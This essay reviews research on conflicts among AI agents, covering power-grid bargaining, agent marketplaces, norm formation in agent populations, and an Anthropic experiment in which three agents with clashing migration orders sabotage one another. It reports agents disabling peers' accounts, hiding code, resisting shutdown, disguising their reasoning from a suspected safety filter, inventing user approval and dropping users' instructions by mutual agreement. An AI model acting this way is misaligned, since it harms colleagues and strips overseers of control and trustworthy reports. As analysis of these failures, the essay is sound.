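|---|---|---|
| Direct bargaining | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the opening demands | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the agents bargained directly, they consistently reached settlements that neither could improve on without hurting the other. But the results varied a lot from trial to trial and often favoured one side. According to the researchers, more structure made the results more even and predictable but somewhat less efficient.

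The averages don't show this pattern clearly. The gap between the two agents' scores is 0.07 for both direct bargaining and the fixed procedure, perhaps because lopsided deals in opposite directions cancelled out. The mediator left the largest average gap, 0.12, and was only slightly better for the cost agent than the midpoint.

Simulating a single hour leaves out much of what matters to a network operator. A battery that discharges now has less energy for the next hour, and agents that met every hour could take turns or return each other's concessions. The researchers also had to create part of the conflict by starting the batteries half full, because a resilience agent in charge all day would have filled them well before the 19th hour. The simulation included no blackout to test whether the reserves were worth their cost.

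Both agents also ran on the same model. Repeating the same hour 20 times shows how much that model's behaviour varies, but it doesn't show how two different models would bargain or whether the methods would rank the same on another network.

### A weighted average that rewards concessions

The formula comes from a game that Reiman, Sadnan and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theoretic Orchestration for Cooperation among Power Distribution System Applications*, proposed for ordinary control programs. The first compromise is the plain average of the opening demands. In each later round, the agents submit new demands, and the formula takes a weighted average of them. In the version for AI agents, each agent's weight is

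weight = distance of its opening demand from the last compromise / distance of its present demand from the last compromise

An agent that hasn't moved has a weight of 1, and one that has halved its distance from the compromise has a weight of 2. If an agent accepts the last compromise without changes, the talks end there.

Suppose the only issue is how much to discharge the batteries, on a scale from 0 to 10. The cost agent opens with 10 and the resilience agent with 0, so the first compromise is 5. The cost agent then comes down to 6 and the resilience agent goes up to 2. The cost agent is now 1 away from the compromise instead of 5, so its weight is 5. The resilience agent is 3 away, so its weight is 5/3. The new compromise is

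(5 × 6 + 5/3 × 2) / (5 + 5/3) = 5

A plain average of 6 and 2 would have been 4, which would have penalized the cost agent for conceding more. The weights remove this penalty but don't reward larger concessions. The compromise stays at 5 whatever each side concedes, as long as neither concedes past 5.

This is because an agent's influence on the compromise is its weight multiplied by its present distance, and this product always equals the distance of its opening demand. Conceding can change the direction of an agent's pull on the compromise, but not its strength. When there is only one issue, the only useful direction is the one the agent started with.

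A second issue gives the agents something to trade. Suppose they must also decide how much diesel to keep in reserve, again from 0 to 10. Each proposal is now a pair of numbers, battery discharge followed by diesel reserve. The cost agent cares mainly about the batteries and opens with (10, 0). The resilience agent cares mainly about the reserve and opens with (0, 10). The first compromise is (5, 5).

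Each agent now accepts the compromise on the issue it cares less about. The cost agent moves to (10, 5) and the resilience agent to (5, 10). They have moved equally far, so their weights are equal, and the new compromise is (7.5, 7.5). Each gets 7.5 instead of 5 on the issue it cares more about.

A plain average would give the same result here, so the weights matter only if one agent concedes and the other doesn't. The table shows what an agent gets on its own important issue after one round.

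| | The other agent holds firm | The other agent concedes |
|---|---|---|
| This agent holds firm | 5 | 7.07 |
| This agent concedes | 5.86 | 7.5 |

Conceding on the minor issue is the better choice in both columns. With a plain average, the agent would get 5 in the left column and 7.5 in the right column whether or not it conceded, so it would have no reason to concede.

But the agent has to know which concession to make. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often miss such trades. In negotiations over several issues, agents that learned what the other side wanted understood it accurately and early. But they didn't reliably demand gains on issues important to them in return for concessions, and final deals depended heavily on opening offers. In the power-grid experiment, the agents had a tool that found their cheapest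 concession, which may have made them look like better negotiators than they were.

Agents can also exploit the formula by exaggerating what they want. If the cost agent in the one-issue example wants 10 but opens with 20, the first compromise is 10, and later concessions don't change it. Equipment limits restrict how far an agent can exaggerate. In the experiment, both agents' ideals were already at those limits, so neither could have demanded more, and the experiment did not test how well the formula works when agents exaggerate.

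Reiman and Mukherjee acknowledge two other drawbacks. The best series of concessions is hard to calculate, especially for a program that tries to predict what the others will do, and the compromise takes many rounds to settle. They describe an alternative that needs only one round. Each program submits one set of requests, and the mediator scales the sets to equal strength, adds them up and picks the feasible settings that best fit the total.

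In a simulation of this alternative, three programs achieved an average of 95.4% of what each could have achieved alone. Giving each device to one program achieved 89.1%, and dividing control by time of day achieved 80.5%. But a program that can guess the others' priorities may be able to gain an unfair advantage by adjusting its requests.

### Agents whose norms clash

The power-grid agents disagreed about quantities, so they could settle on a figure in between. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (March 2026), Huang, Jiang and colleagues gave three agents demands that were harder to reconcile. The agents had ten rounds to plan a cultural festival, and their prompts gave them the values of an East Asian community, a South Asian religious community and a modern Western one.

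The first agent wanted a large performance at midday, when the second wanted absolute silence. The second wanted visitors to take off their shoes in sacred areas, but the third wanted them to keep their shoes on for safety. For food, the first wanted a banquet at round tables, the second wanted vegetarian dishes kept strictly separate, and the third wanted a buffet.

After each round, a fourth agent summarised the positions, listed the conflicts and scored the group's progress from 0 to 10, with 8 counting as agreement. In two of three runs, the score stayed near 5. In the third, it reached 8 only occasionally, from round 7 onwards. Partial concessions didn't help much. In one run, the first agent offered to move the performance from noon to eleven, but the second called silence at midday a "spiritual necessity" and the compromise failed.

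The researchers then changed only the fourth agent's prompt, so that it also proposed compromises. For example, it suggested keeping part of midday silent and rescheduling the performance. It also suggested replacing the shoe rule with flooring and barriers that would keep people equally safe. Scores rose sharply by the second or third round in all three runs and mostly ended between 9 and 10.

The fourth agent had become a mediator, and it helped by suggesting options that preserved the purpose behind each side's demand. The agents in the power-grid experiment may have managed without a mediator because every possible deal was a set of numbers that their tools could search.

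The comparison used only three runs of each version. The same agent also proposed the compromises and scored the progress, so it may have scored plans based on its own ideas too generously. A separate judge would have made the comparison more convincing.

### Whether a stronger model gets better terms

The two power-grid agents ran on the same model, but an agent that bargains for a company or a person may well face a stronger agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in a market for second-hand goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got a budget of $100. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting them.

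Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. The employees exchanged goods based on the deals from one of the Opus-only markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

The stronger model got better prices both as a seller and as a buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller received an average of $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial because the median price was only $12. In one case, the same person sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer in two markets, for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. In the mixed markets, people also completed about two more deals when Opus represented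 them.

If both sides switched from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects would nearly cancel out, and the average price would rise by only 23 cents. Much of the benefit of a stronger agent therefore seems to come at the other side's expense. The extra deals may be a real gain, although other people might otherwise have made some of them. Anthropic notes that Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities, in which case these figures overstate their skill at haggling.

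People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. A principal who can't see how a better agent would have done has little reason to complain or pay for an upgrade.

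Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics received about $6 more per item, but they had also set much higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was about $1 and could have been chance. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, though, and some asked their agents to be nice. Companies with more at stake might give their agents very different instructions.

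An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), compared different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen models and also found that the larger ones got better deals, both as buyers and as sellers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that size is a less reliable advantage between models from different companies. In that study, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller over quantity and payment. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was.

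Within a model family, the stronger model still did better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the joint gain, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But when the companies' best models faced each other, Alibaba's kept only 27% of the gain as a seller, compared with 48% for Google's.

Stronger models were more clearly valuable for avoiding bad deals. In 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted a contract that lost it money. This happened in 0.6% of negotiations between mid-level models and never between the strongest ones. A firm that uses a cheap model could catch these mistakes with a simple program that checks whether each contract is profitable before the agent signs it.

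The agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations but took about three rounds on average, whereas the theory predicted 1.25. Under the penalty for delay that the researchers assumed, this delay wasted 21% to 34% of the possible gain.

Instructions about patience mattered more here than instructions did in Project Deal. The prompts told both agents how much value each side would lose by waiting. These figures accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's settings could explain. In Rubinstein's model, patience is a trait of the bargainer, but an AI agent's owner can set it in the prompt. Doing so doesn't reduce what the owner actually loses by waiting, so an agent that is too patient may hold out for a better price that doesn't make up for the delay. The best patience setting also depended on the AI model and on whether it was buying or selling.

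An agent can also bargain well for something its owner doesn't want. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which employees' agents traded books, examined this problem more closely. After a five-minute chat, an agent was right 61% of the time about which of two books its owner would prefer, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners. When Anthropic reran the market with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

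### A scale of central control

A designer could choose from many more methods than the three in the power-grid experiment. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) describes ten methods for AI agents that manage telecommunications networks. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft was published in June as an individual submission, has no official standing, and expires on 12 December 2026.

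The slides for the draft *Inter-Agent Conflict and Coordination* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) arrange nine of the methods by how much central control they involve.

| Central control | Method | How it settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Most | Arbitration | A coordinator decides, for example by priority |
| | Regulation | Rules limit what agents may do |
| Medium | Combined scoring | A program picks the action with the best total score across the agents' goals |
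| | Negotiation | Agents exchange offers and concessions |
| | Argumentation | Agents argue for and against each option, with a formal model of which argument defeats which |
| | Constraint optimisation | Agents' demands become weighted constraints, and an algorithm finds the joint plan with the lowest cost |
| | Voting | A voting rule combines the agents' preferences |
| Least | Markets | Agents bid, and prices determine who gets what |
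| | Joint learning | Agents learn to coordinate from experience |

The tenth method is to test the agents' plans on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, and reject those that cause problems. It can be combined with any of the others.

The order is partly a matter of judgement. The draft's stated ranking is also by central control, but it lists markets third and regulation seventh, while the slides list markets eighth and regulation second. The rules in the table come from whoever designs or runs the system, so they are not norms like those of the Shasta County ranchers. A norm that grows out of the agents' own dealings would be closer to joint learning, at the other end of the scale.

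Direct bargaining between the cost and resilience agents falls between combined scoring and arbitration. The weighted-average method resembles combined scoring, but it doesn't use the agents' scores and instead estimates their priorities from their concessions. When it imposes its last compromise after ten rounds, it becomes arbitration.

According to Janz and colleagues, the choice of method depends largely on whether anyone can see the conflict in advance. If one agent must keep a phone mast's data rate below 5 megabits a second and another must keep it above 8, a program can find the contradiction by comparing their instructions. But if one agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage and another's power-saving feature cancels the improvement, each instruction looks harmless on its own.

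Differences in how quickly agents act can cause similar trouble. In one of the draft's examples, a network operator increases the capacity of one service. The agent that manages radio signals takes capacity from a neighbouring service within a fraction of a second, and another agent starts admitting more users. A third agent needs seconds or minutes to reroute the traffic. Until it finishes, the neighbouring service is too slow, although every agent is doing its job correctly. Bargaining wouldn't prevent this unless the agents knew that their actions conflicted.

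The draft therefore recommends combining methods. Rules first exclude unsafe actions, then a method suited to the type of conflict chooses among the rest. The digital twin tests the choice before it takes effect. If something still goes wrong, the system returns to its last working settings and calls a human operator.

When an AI agent and a network's existing management system can both change the same equipment, Janz and colleagues consider the two hardest to coordinate if they are peers. They recommend placing the agent inside the management system, where an authority already exists to settle conflicts. For agents that work across several networks, they allow for bargaining and markets.

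The draft contains no experiments supporting these recommendations. It also does not specify what should happen when the methods it combines conflict, as the controller's order and the TCAS instruction did over Überlingen.

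## Three AI agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic studied a conflict in which three agents must each rewrite the same program in a different programming language. It published the experiment in August 2026, alongside its game-building swarms. The three agents have no middle ground like the one available to the cost agent and the resilience agent, which could settle on a number between charging a battery and discharging it.

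In each episode, three copies of the same Claude model worked on separate virtual machines. A fourth machine held an application's Python backend, the code that runs on a server. Anthropic told one agent to move the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

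An agent could finish its work and then find the backend running in another language. Restoring its own version undid another agent's work. The agents also had administrator rights, so they could interfere with each other's accounts and programs as well as the code. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that Anthropic itself had granted those rights.

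### Mistaking instructions for hostility

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another, although nobody had told them to attack anyone. They shut down each other's programs, disabled each other's accounts and disguised their own code. Some wrote programs that continued the attack automatically.

The evidence for hostility was much weaker than it may have looked. Suppose the Rust agent starts out thinking that a stranger who replaces its work has a 1 in 20 chance of being a saboteur and is otherwise following instructions. The stranger then replaces the work three times in a row. A saboteur would do that, but so would an agent with orders to install Go, so the chance of sabotage is still 1 in 20, however often the stranger replaces the work.

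Retaliation makes the evidence even harder to interpret. If the Rust agent disables the Go agent's account, the Go agent will probably try to regain access and protect itself, whether or not it was hostile before. The Rust agent then sees behaviour that looks like an attack but was caused by its own action.

Agents can also blame the wrong party. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a case from the company's internal use. Faulty software had sometimes put several agents that were solving maths problems in the same workspace. Many shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some wrongly decided that a safety filter was scanning their reasoning for forbidden words and stopping them, so they began disguising their vocabulary. These agents had no conflicting instructions, and separate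 workspaces would have solved the problem.

Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher quoted in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, thinks two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. The robots that competed for goals on a grid didn't have this problem, since each knew that the others existed and were on the same team. Of the conflicts that Sinishaw and colleagues recorded, 82% involved only two robots. Anthropic's agents, however, had to discover that they had peers before they could reason about what those peers wanted.

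### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. The last column shows who ends up choosing the backend's language.

| Outcome | What happens | Who chooses the language |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locks the others out | The agent with control |
| Passivity | All but one agent stop taking part | The agent that carries on |
| Truce | All the agents agree on a way to end the conflict | Whoever the agents leave it to, or a test they agree on |
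| Unsettled | None of these happens within four hours | Nobody |

About 98% of Mythos 5's 120 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens unresolved. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Anthropic gives an exact percentage only for Mythos 5.

In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. These episodes count as truces, just like those in which the agents talked before doing any harm. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked out their peers before resolving the conflict productively, and concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

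An agent that has locked out its peers also has a much better disagreement point. If talks fail, it keeps the server and installs its own language. Restoring access removes that advantage and makes the later agreement fairer. But its peers may still concede more than they otherwise would, because they have seen that it can lock them out again.

One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the other agents' access, which it called "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It then weighed that harm against an endless fight that would leave the server unusable. This reasoning is dangerous when all three agents can follow it, because each can then see locking out the others as the way to stop the fighting.

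A high rate of truces doesn't show that a model is restrained in general, either. For the June system card, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which Claude had acted destructively, such as by deleting files without permission, and had several models continue from just before the destructive action. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to do wider damage. It was also more likely to go beyond what the user had asked for. Such behaviour was rare even in this test, with 1–2% of sessions flagged.

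### Asking a person or holding a contest

In many episodes, the agents stopped fighting once they realised that their peers had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Anthropic had given them no way to talk to each other, so they left messages in text files and in the notes attached to code changes, where they apologised and explained what each was trying to do. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and admitted that it had behaved badly itself by running a hidden program.

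Anthropic suspects that a model needs to think about what its peers know and how they will react. It attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to their repeated failure to do so. The similarity of the three copies may have helped the better models here, as it helped the robots on the grid, but it can also prolong a fight if every copy assumes the others are hostile.

After many of these truces, the agents removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. This escalation to a principal returns the choice of language to someone who may have the authority to make it. The three users would at least know about the conflict, though if they still disagreed, they would need a common manager or a deal of their own.

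In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves by comparing versions of the backend in the three languages and agreeing to keep whichever performed best. The Rust agent reasoned that everyone should accept an objective criterion they could all check. It also expected Rust to win, and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". Elsewhere it reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing a measure to favour Rust. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents politely gave up the codebase.

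A contest can be perfectly honest and still favour whoever chose the criterion. Suppose the three versions compare as follows.

| | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled per second | 50,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| Days needed to finish the migration | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Staff who already know the language | 2 | 5 | 9 |

Each language does best on one measure. All three measures are objective and easy to check, and a company might reasonably care about any of them. Once the agents have agreed to measure speed, they can already predict the result, so running the test adds little.

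People sometimes make such choices fairer by agreeing on the criterion before anyone knows who will benefit. That was hardly possible here, because all three agents ran on the same model, and a model that can program in Rust, Go and TypeScript has also learned roughly how fast they are. The Go and TypeScript agents could presumably predict that Rust would win. They may have accepted the contest because they considered speed a good reason to choose a language, or because they wanted to end the conflict and any defensible criterion would do.

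### Whether an agent may give up its user's instruction

*The Agents Called a Truce* argues that in the contest episodes the truce succeeded but the delegation failed. Two users had asked for a migration, and their agents dropped it under an agreement neither user had seen. People in Project Deal had volunteered to let agents strike deals for them, but nobody had asked the agents on the server to negotiate over the choice of language.

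The backend could run in only one language, so at least two of the three users were bound to be disappointed. The loss of two migrations therefore isn't enough to show that the agents did anything wrong. The more serious complaint is that the agents decided which two users would lose their migrations.

The losing agents were arguably right to stop. People rarely state everything they care about in an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks an agent to buy new shoes and obviously also cares about the size and price. Someone who asks for a backend in Go probably doesn't want the agent to disable a colleague's account or take down the server to get it. If continuing means doing such things, stopping is closer to what the user wants than following the instruction literally.

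An agent that concedes a programming language after losing a contest shows restraint that agents in other incidents have lacked. In a review of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic identified a recurring problem of recklessness, which it defined as a willingness to do harm "in the narrow pursuit of a task". In the incident that most worried the company, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed.

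However, the losing agents did more than stop. The Go agent could have left the server alone and told its user why. Instead, it handed over the codebase and accepted that speed should decide the matter, even though its user had already made a different choice about what the application should be like.

The agents may also have lacked the information to choose well. Perhaps the Go user's team knows no Rust, or plans to connect the backend to another program written in Go. An agent might not know this, and even if it did, the group might ignore it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. The facts they all had pointed to the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have decided the choice. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running on Mythos 5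 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time.

A promise between agents can also conflict with a later instruction from a user. Suppose the Go agent has agreed to accept the contest, and an hour later its user tells it to install Go after all. If it keeps its promise, the agent would be putting an agreement with two other agents above its own principal. But if it obeys its user, its promise was worth little to the Rust agent, and the fight may start again.

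The agents could avoid much of this trouble by temporarily agreeing to leave the shared server alone until their users had decided. This would stop the damage without committing any user to a language. They could even run the contest and send the results to the users as evidence. On this view, an agent may pause work on an instruction to prevent harm, and may propose a compromise, but it needs its principal's consent to abandon the instruction permanently.

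Anthropic describes a trade-off between the benefits of autonomy and people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. The contest is a good example because the agents appeared to behave well. They were polite and kept their agreement, so a user who saw only a working Rust backend would have little reason to suspect that anyone had overruled two requests.

### What it would have cost to ask

An agent that stops to ask delays its work and takes up someone's time. Suppose a pause would cost the company $600, and correcting a wrong choice of language would cost $6,000. If the users would answer correctly, asking is worthwhile whenever the agents' own choice has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a contest between the agents did no better than picking one of the three languages at random, the result would be wrong two times out of three, for an average loss of $4,000.

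Even a group that was right 85% of the time would lose $900 on average, more than the cost of the pause. If the wrong language cost only $2,000 to fix, the average loss would be $300, and the group would do better to decide for itself. So whether asking is worthwhile depends on how easily someone can undo the choice. Keeping the old Python version and a copy of each new one would make a mistake much cheaper to fix.

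Pausing would probably have caused little trouble in this case. The agents were replacing an existing backend, so the company could presumably have kept using it while they waited. They could also have kept working on their own versions in separate places, at the risk of wasting two of the three. To resolve the conflict, somebody only had to say which language to use.

If agents ask about every small doubt, a person who supervises many of them can become as overloaded as the manager with too many disputes, and may start approving requests without reading them. When Anthropic tests whether Claude follows its constitution, one measure is whether the model recognizes that caution has downsides instead of assuming that it is always correct. But three agents repeatedly undoing each other's work is more than a small doubt, and they would learn very little by continuing after the first exchange.

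Asking also helps only if the agent waits for a real answer. The June system card describes an agent that made up a message from its user approving a change to an experiment, then made the change. In another case, an agent cited its supervisor, also an AI agent, as authority to edit a running job, although both had acknowledged a human's instruction not to. These cases came from categories of behaviour that Anthropic found in less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

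*The Agents Called a Truce* therefore recommends rules that agents can't change by agreement. When the system detected conflicting instructions or repeated overwriting, it would stop the work and return the decision to a person. Agents would have only the permissions their tasks required, and a check independent of their consensus would determine whether they had done what the user wanted. Fowler similarly recommends human approval for sensitive actions.

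If such limits had allowed each agent only to propose a new backend, which a person then had to install, the agents would have produced three competing proposals and none could have locked the others out. The disadvantage is that someone has to review every proposal, including the great majority that cause no conflict.

### From a staged conflict to real use

The experiment doesn't measure how often agents come into conflict in practice, because Anthropic built the conflict into every episode. The 98% describes what Mythos 5 does once a conflict exists. The share of real conflicts that end well may differ, because those conflicts will involve other tasks and permissions, and often a person who notices the problem within four hours.

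Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but doesn't identify the case. It may have been the maths agents fighting in the shared workspace, the only such case that its monitoring of Mythos 5 had found by June. Anthropic called such fighting very rare, but companies that run many agents with broad permissions could see more of it.

All three agents in each episode also ran on the same model, and every model was a version of Claude. A group of different models might find it harder to reach a truce, since an agent could no longer predict its peers from what it would do itself. A model quicker to use force might also lock out a more patient one before they have worked out what the conflict is about.

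In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from outside the Claude family. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba on everyday tasks in which simulated users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, but the kind of misbehavior varied considerably with the model and setting.

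The remedies also varied by task. Agents that shared a budget did better with a designated leader and clearly stated priorities. For group food orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more of the failed orders than running them again.

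## Coding agents that share one machine and the rules they invent

The three agents on Anthropic's server had one conflict and at most four hours to settle it. Coding agents that share a machine for a long series of jobs face the same conflict repeatedly, so they have more reason to develop rules for it. They may negotiate those rules, but simple games show how a group can also arrive at one without discussion, because each agent repeats what worked last time.

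### How a group settles on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) had language models play the naming game. In the standard version, 24 copies of one model could choose from ten letters. The researchers repeatedly paired two copies at random, and each picked a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see the results of its last five games. The prompt described a single partner and didn't mention the group.

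Two copies that pick letters at random match in only one game out of ten, so each loses 35 points a game on average. If everyone uses the same letter, each gains 100 points a game. With three of the four models, the group had settled on one letter by about the 15th round, while Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 also agreed, at about the same speed, and so did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

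The ten letters were equally good, but some won much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the choice to Q and M. Without any history, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, a rate consistent with chance. Yet M won in all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents. It also won in all 40 groups with Llama 3, 36 with Llama 2 and 26 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The bias came from how the model responded to its history. After one game, Llama 3.1 almost always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't. After two mismatches, a copy that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while a copy that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, 56% of choices were M, so matches on M were more likely than matches on Q, and M's lead grew. A developer who tested one agent at a time would have concluded that the model had no preference.

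### Groups that are too large to agree

An experiment published in *Science Advances* in 2026 used neither points nor memory. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) randomly assigned each agent one of two meaningless options. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it all the others' current choices and asked it to choose again. Each agent got about ten turns. The prompts never told the agents to agree or to follow the majority, according to *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026).

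Most of the ten models followed it anyway, and one formula described nearly all of them:

chance of choosing an option = ½ × [1 + tanh(β × lead)]

An option's lead is its share of the group minus the other option's share. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and β, the majority force, measures how strongly the model follows the crowd. Suppose 60% of agents hold option A, which gives it a lead of 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent chooses A with a probability of about 60%, so the majority doesn't grow. If β is 3.75, a value that fits GPT-4 Turbo's results, the probability is 82% and the majority grows quickly.

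Complete agreement also requires that no agent deviates. When everyone holds A and β is 2, each agent still has a 1.8% chance of choosing B on its turn. That averages 0.4 dissenters in a group of 20, which will often be unanimous, and 18 in a group of 1,000, which will practically never be. The β needed for unanimity is roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

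For most models, β also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups would stop agreeing at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. When 150 Llama 3 agents failed to agree, the researchers split them by opinion and let each part try again. The splitting stopped once the groups were small enough.

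These limits depend on the task as well as the model. In the naming game, a group of 200 copies of Llama 3 70B, far above the limit of 30, settled on one letter. Those agents earned points for matching and remembered their own games, either of which may have helped. All the models in both experiments are old, and in the second experiment the more capable models generally agreed in larger groups, so current models may have no limit that matters in practice.

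Agreement isn't always desirable, though. Neither option in this experiment was better than the other, but the same team found in a follow-up study that groups of individually well-behaved agents can unanimously make the wrong decision, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

### How a few agents can overturn a convention

Once a group has a convention, an agent that departs from it alone usually loses points. But a subgroup that always uses a different name, even when it loses points, can sometimes get everyone else to adopt that name.

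Suppose every ordinary agent uses whichever name it met more often in its last five games. If 10% of a large group always use the new name, an ordinary agent has less than a 1% chance of having met it in at least three of those games. Only about 1% of ordinary agents use the new name at any time, so the old convention survives. If 20% always use the new name, that chance starts at about 6%. The agents that switch then spread the new name too, so the share of ordinary agents using it rises to 10%, 14%, 18% and eventually 100%. The new name takes over once more than about 16.5% of the group always use it.

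Real language models weigh their history less evenly, and their tipping points vary widely. Ashery and colleagues started with groups that fully agreed on the letter Q or M, then added agents committed to the other letter.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
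| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure. In Llama 2 groups, committed agents could overturn M only if they were a majority. Llama 3's figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, because its agents remembered only three games and the researchers ran only three trials of each case. In a similar experiment with people, the tipping point was about 25%.

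An operator who relies on a convention needs to know how easily it can change. One compromised agent was enough to overturn the weaker name in a group of 48, but the stronger name held against as many as five.

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that could argue, unlike the committed agents in the naming game, which could only repeat a letter. Two teams of five agents played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, and each team discussed its move and then voted. Teams of the unmodified model Qwen3-14B cooperated 24.8% of the time. When one of the five agents was a copy trained on persuasive arguments for cooperation, the rate rose to 62.2%.

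Hsing and colleagues then let the trained agent announce its vote but not argue for it, and the rate fell to 38%, so about two-thirds of the agent's effect came from its arguments. They trained their agents only to cooperate, but someone could presumably use the same training to make an agent argue for a harmful norm.

### One round of an auction for machine time

In *SCARCE*, five agents shared a computer that only one of them could use at a time, and they had to settle who used it while trying to finish their own work. Each agent had to rebuild a program using only its documentation and a compiled copy that the agent could run but not take apart. Agents needed time on the shared computer to run anything. Each agent normally had 25 minutes and 1,000 credits per task, and each run had up to four tasks. Time spent waiting for the computer counted towards the deadline, but time spent negotiating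 didn't.

A round begins when agents ask for machine time, up to 300 seconds each. Each agent publicly states the queue position it wants, how long it needs and how much it will pay. It then gives its reasons and can exchange private messages with the others. Finally, each agent votes by ranking everyone. The scheduler runs the agents in the agreed order, and each starts as soon as the one ahead finishes. An agent pays its own bid when its turn begins, or nothing if it doesn't get a place.

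In the first round of one run, three agents each wanted the first 120-second turn. They bid 250, 220 and 150 credits, and in their messages they agreed to go in that order. The lowest bidder expected to wait 240 seconds and pay 150 credits for last place. If the others ranked bids by price, it would have got the same place by bidding zero.

This gives agents a reason to make deals. Two agents that keep outbidding each other for first place both run down their credits, but if they take turns, both can bid less. The agents' instructions were to rank each other mainly by price, but no program enforced this. The ballots decided the order, so the agents could add rules of their own.

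### Tie-breaks and exceptions

Agents often bid the same amount, and the prompts didn't include a rule for breaking ties. One agent proposed giving priority to the lowest task number because it was "the only rule every reasoning block can replicate without coordination". Another agent later cited this as the established rule. The rule is similar to comparing aircraft addresses in TCAS, but the agent with the lowest number wins every tie until the next task.

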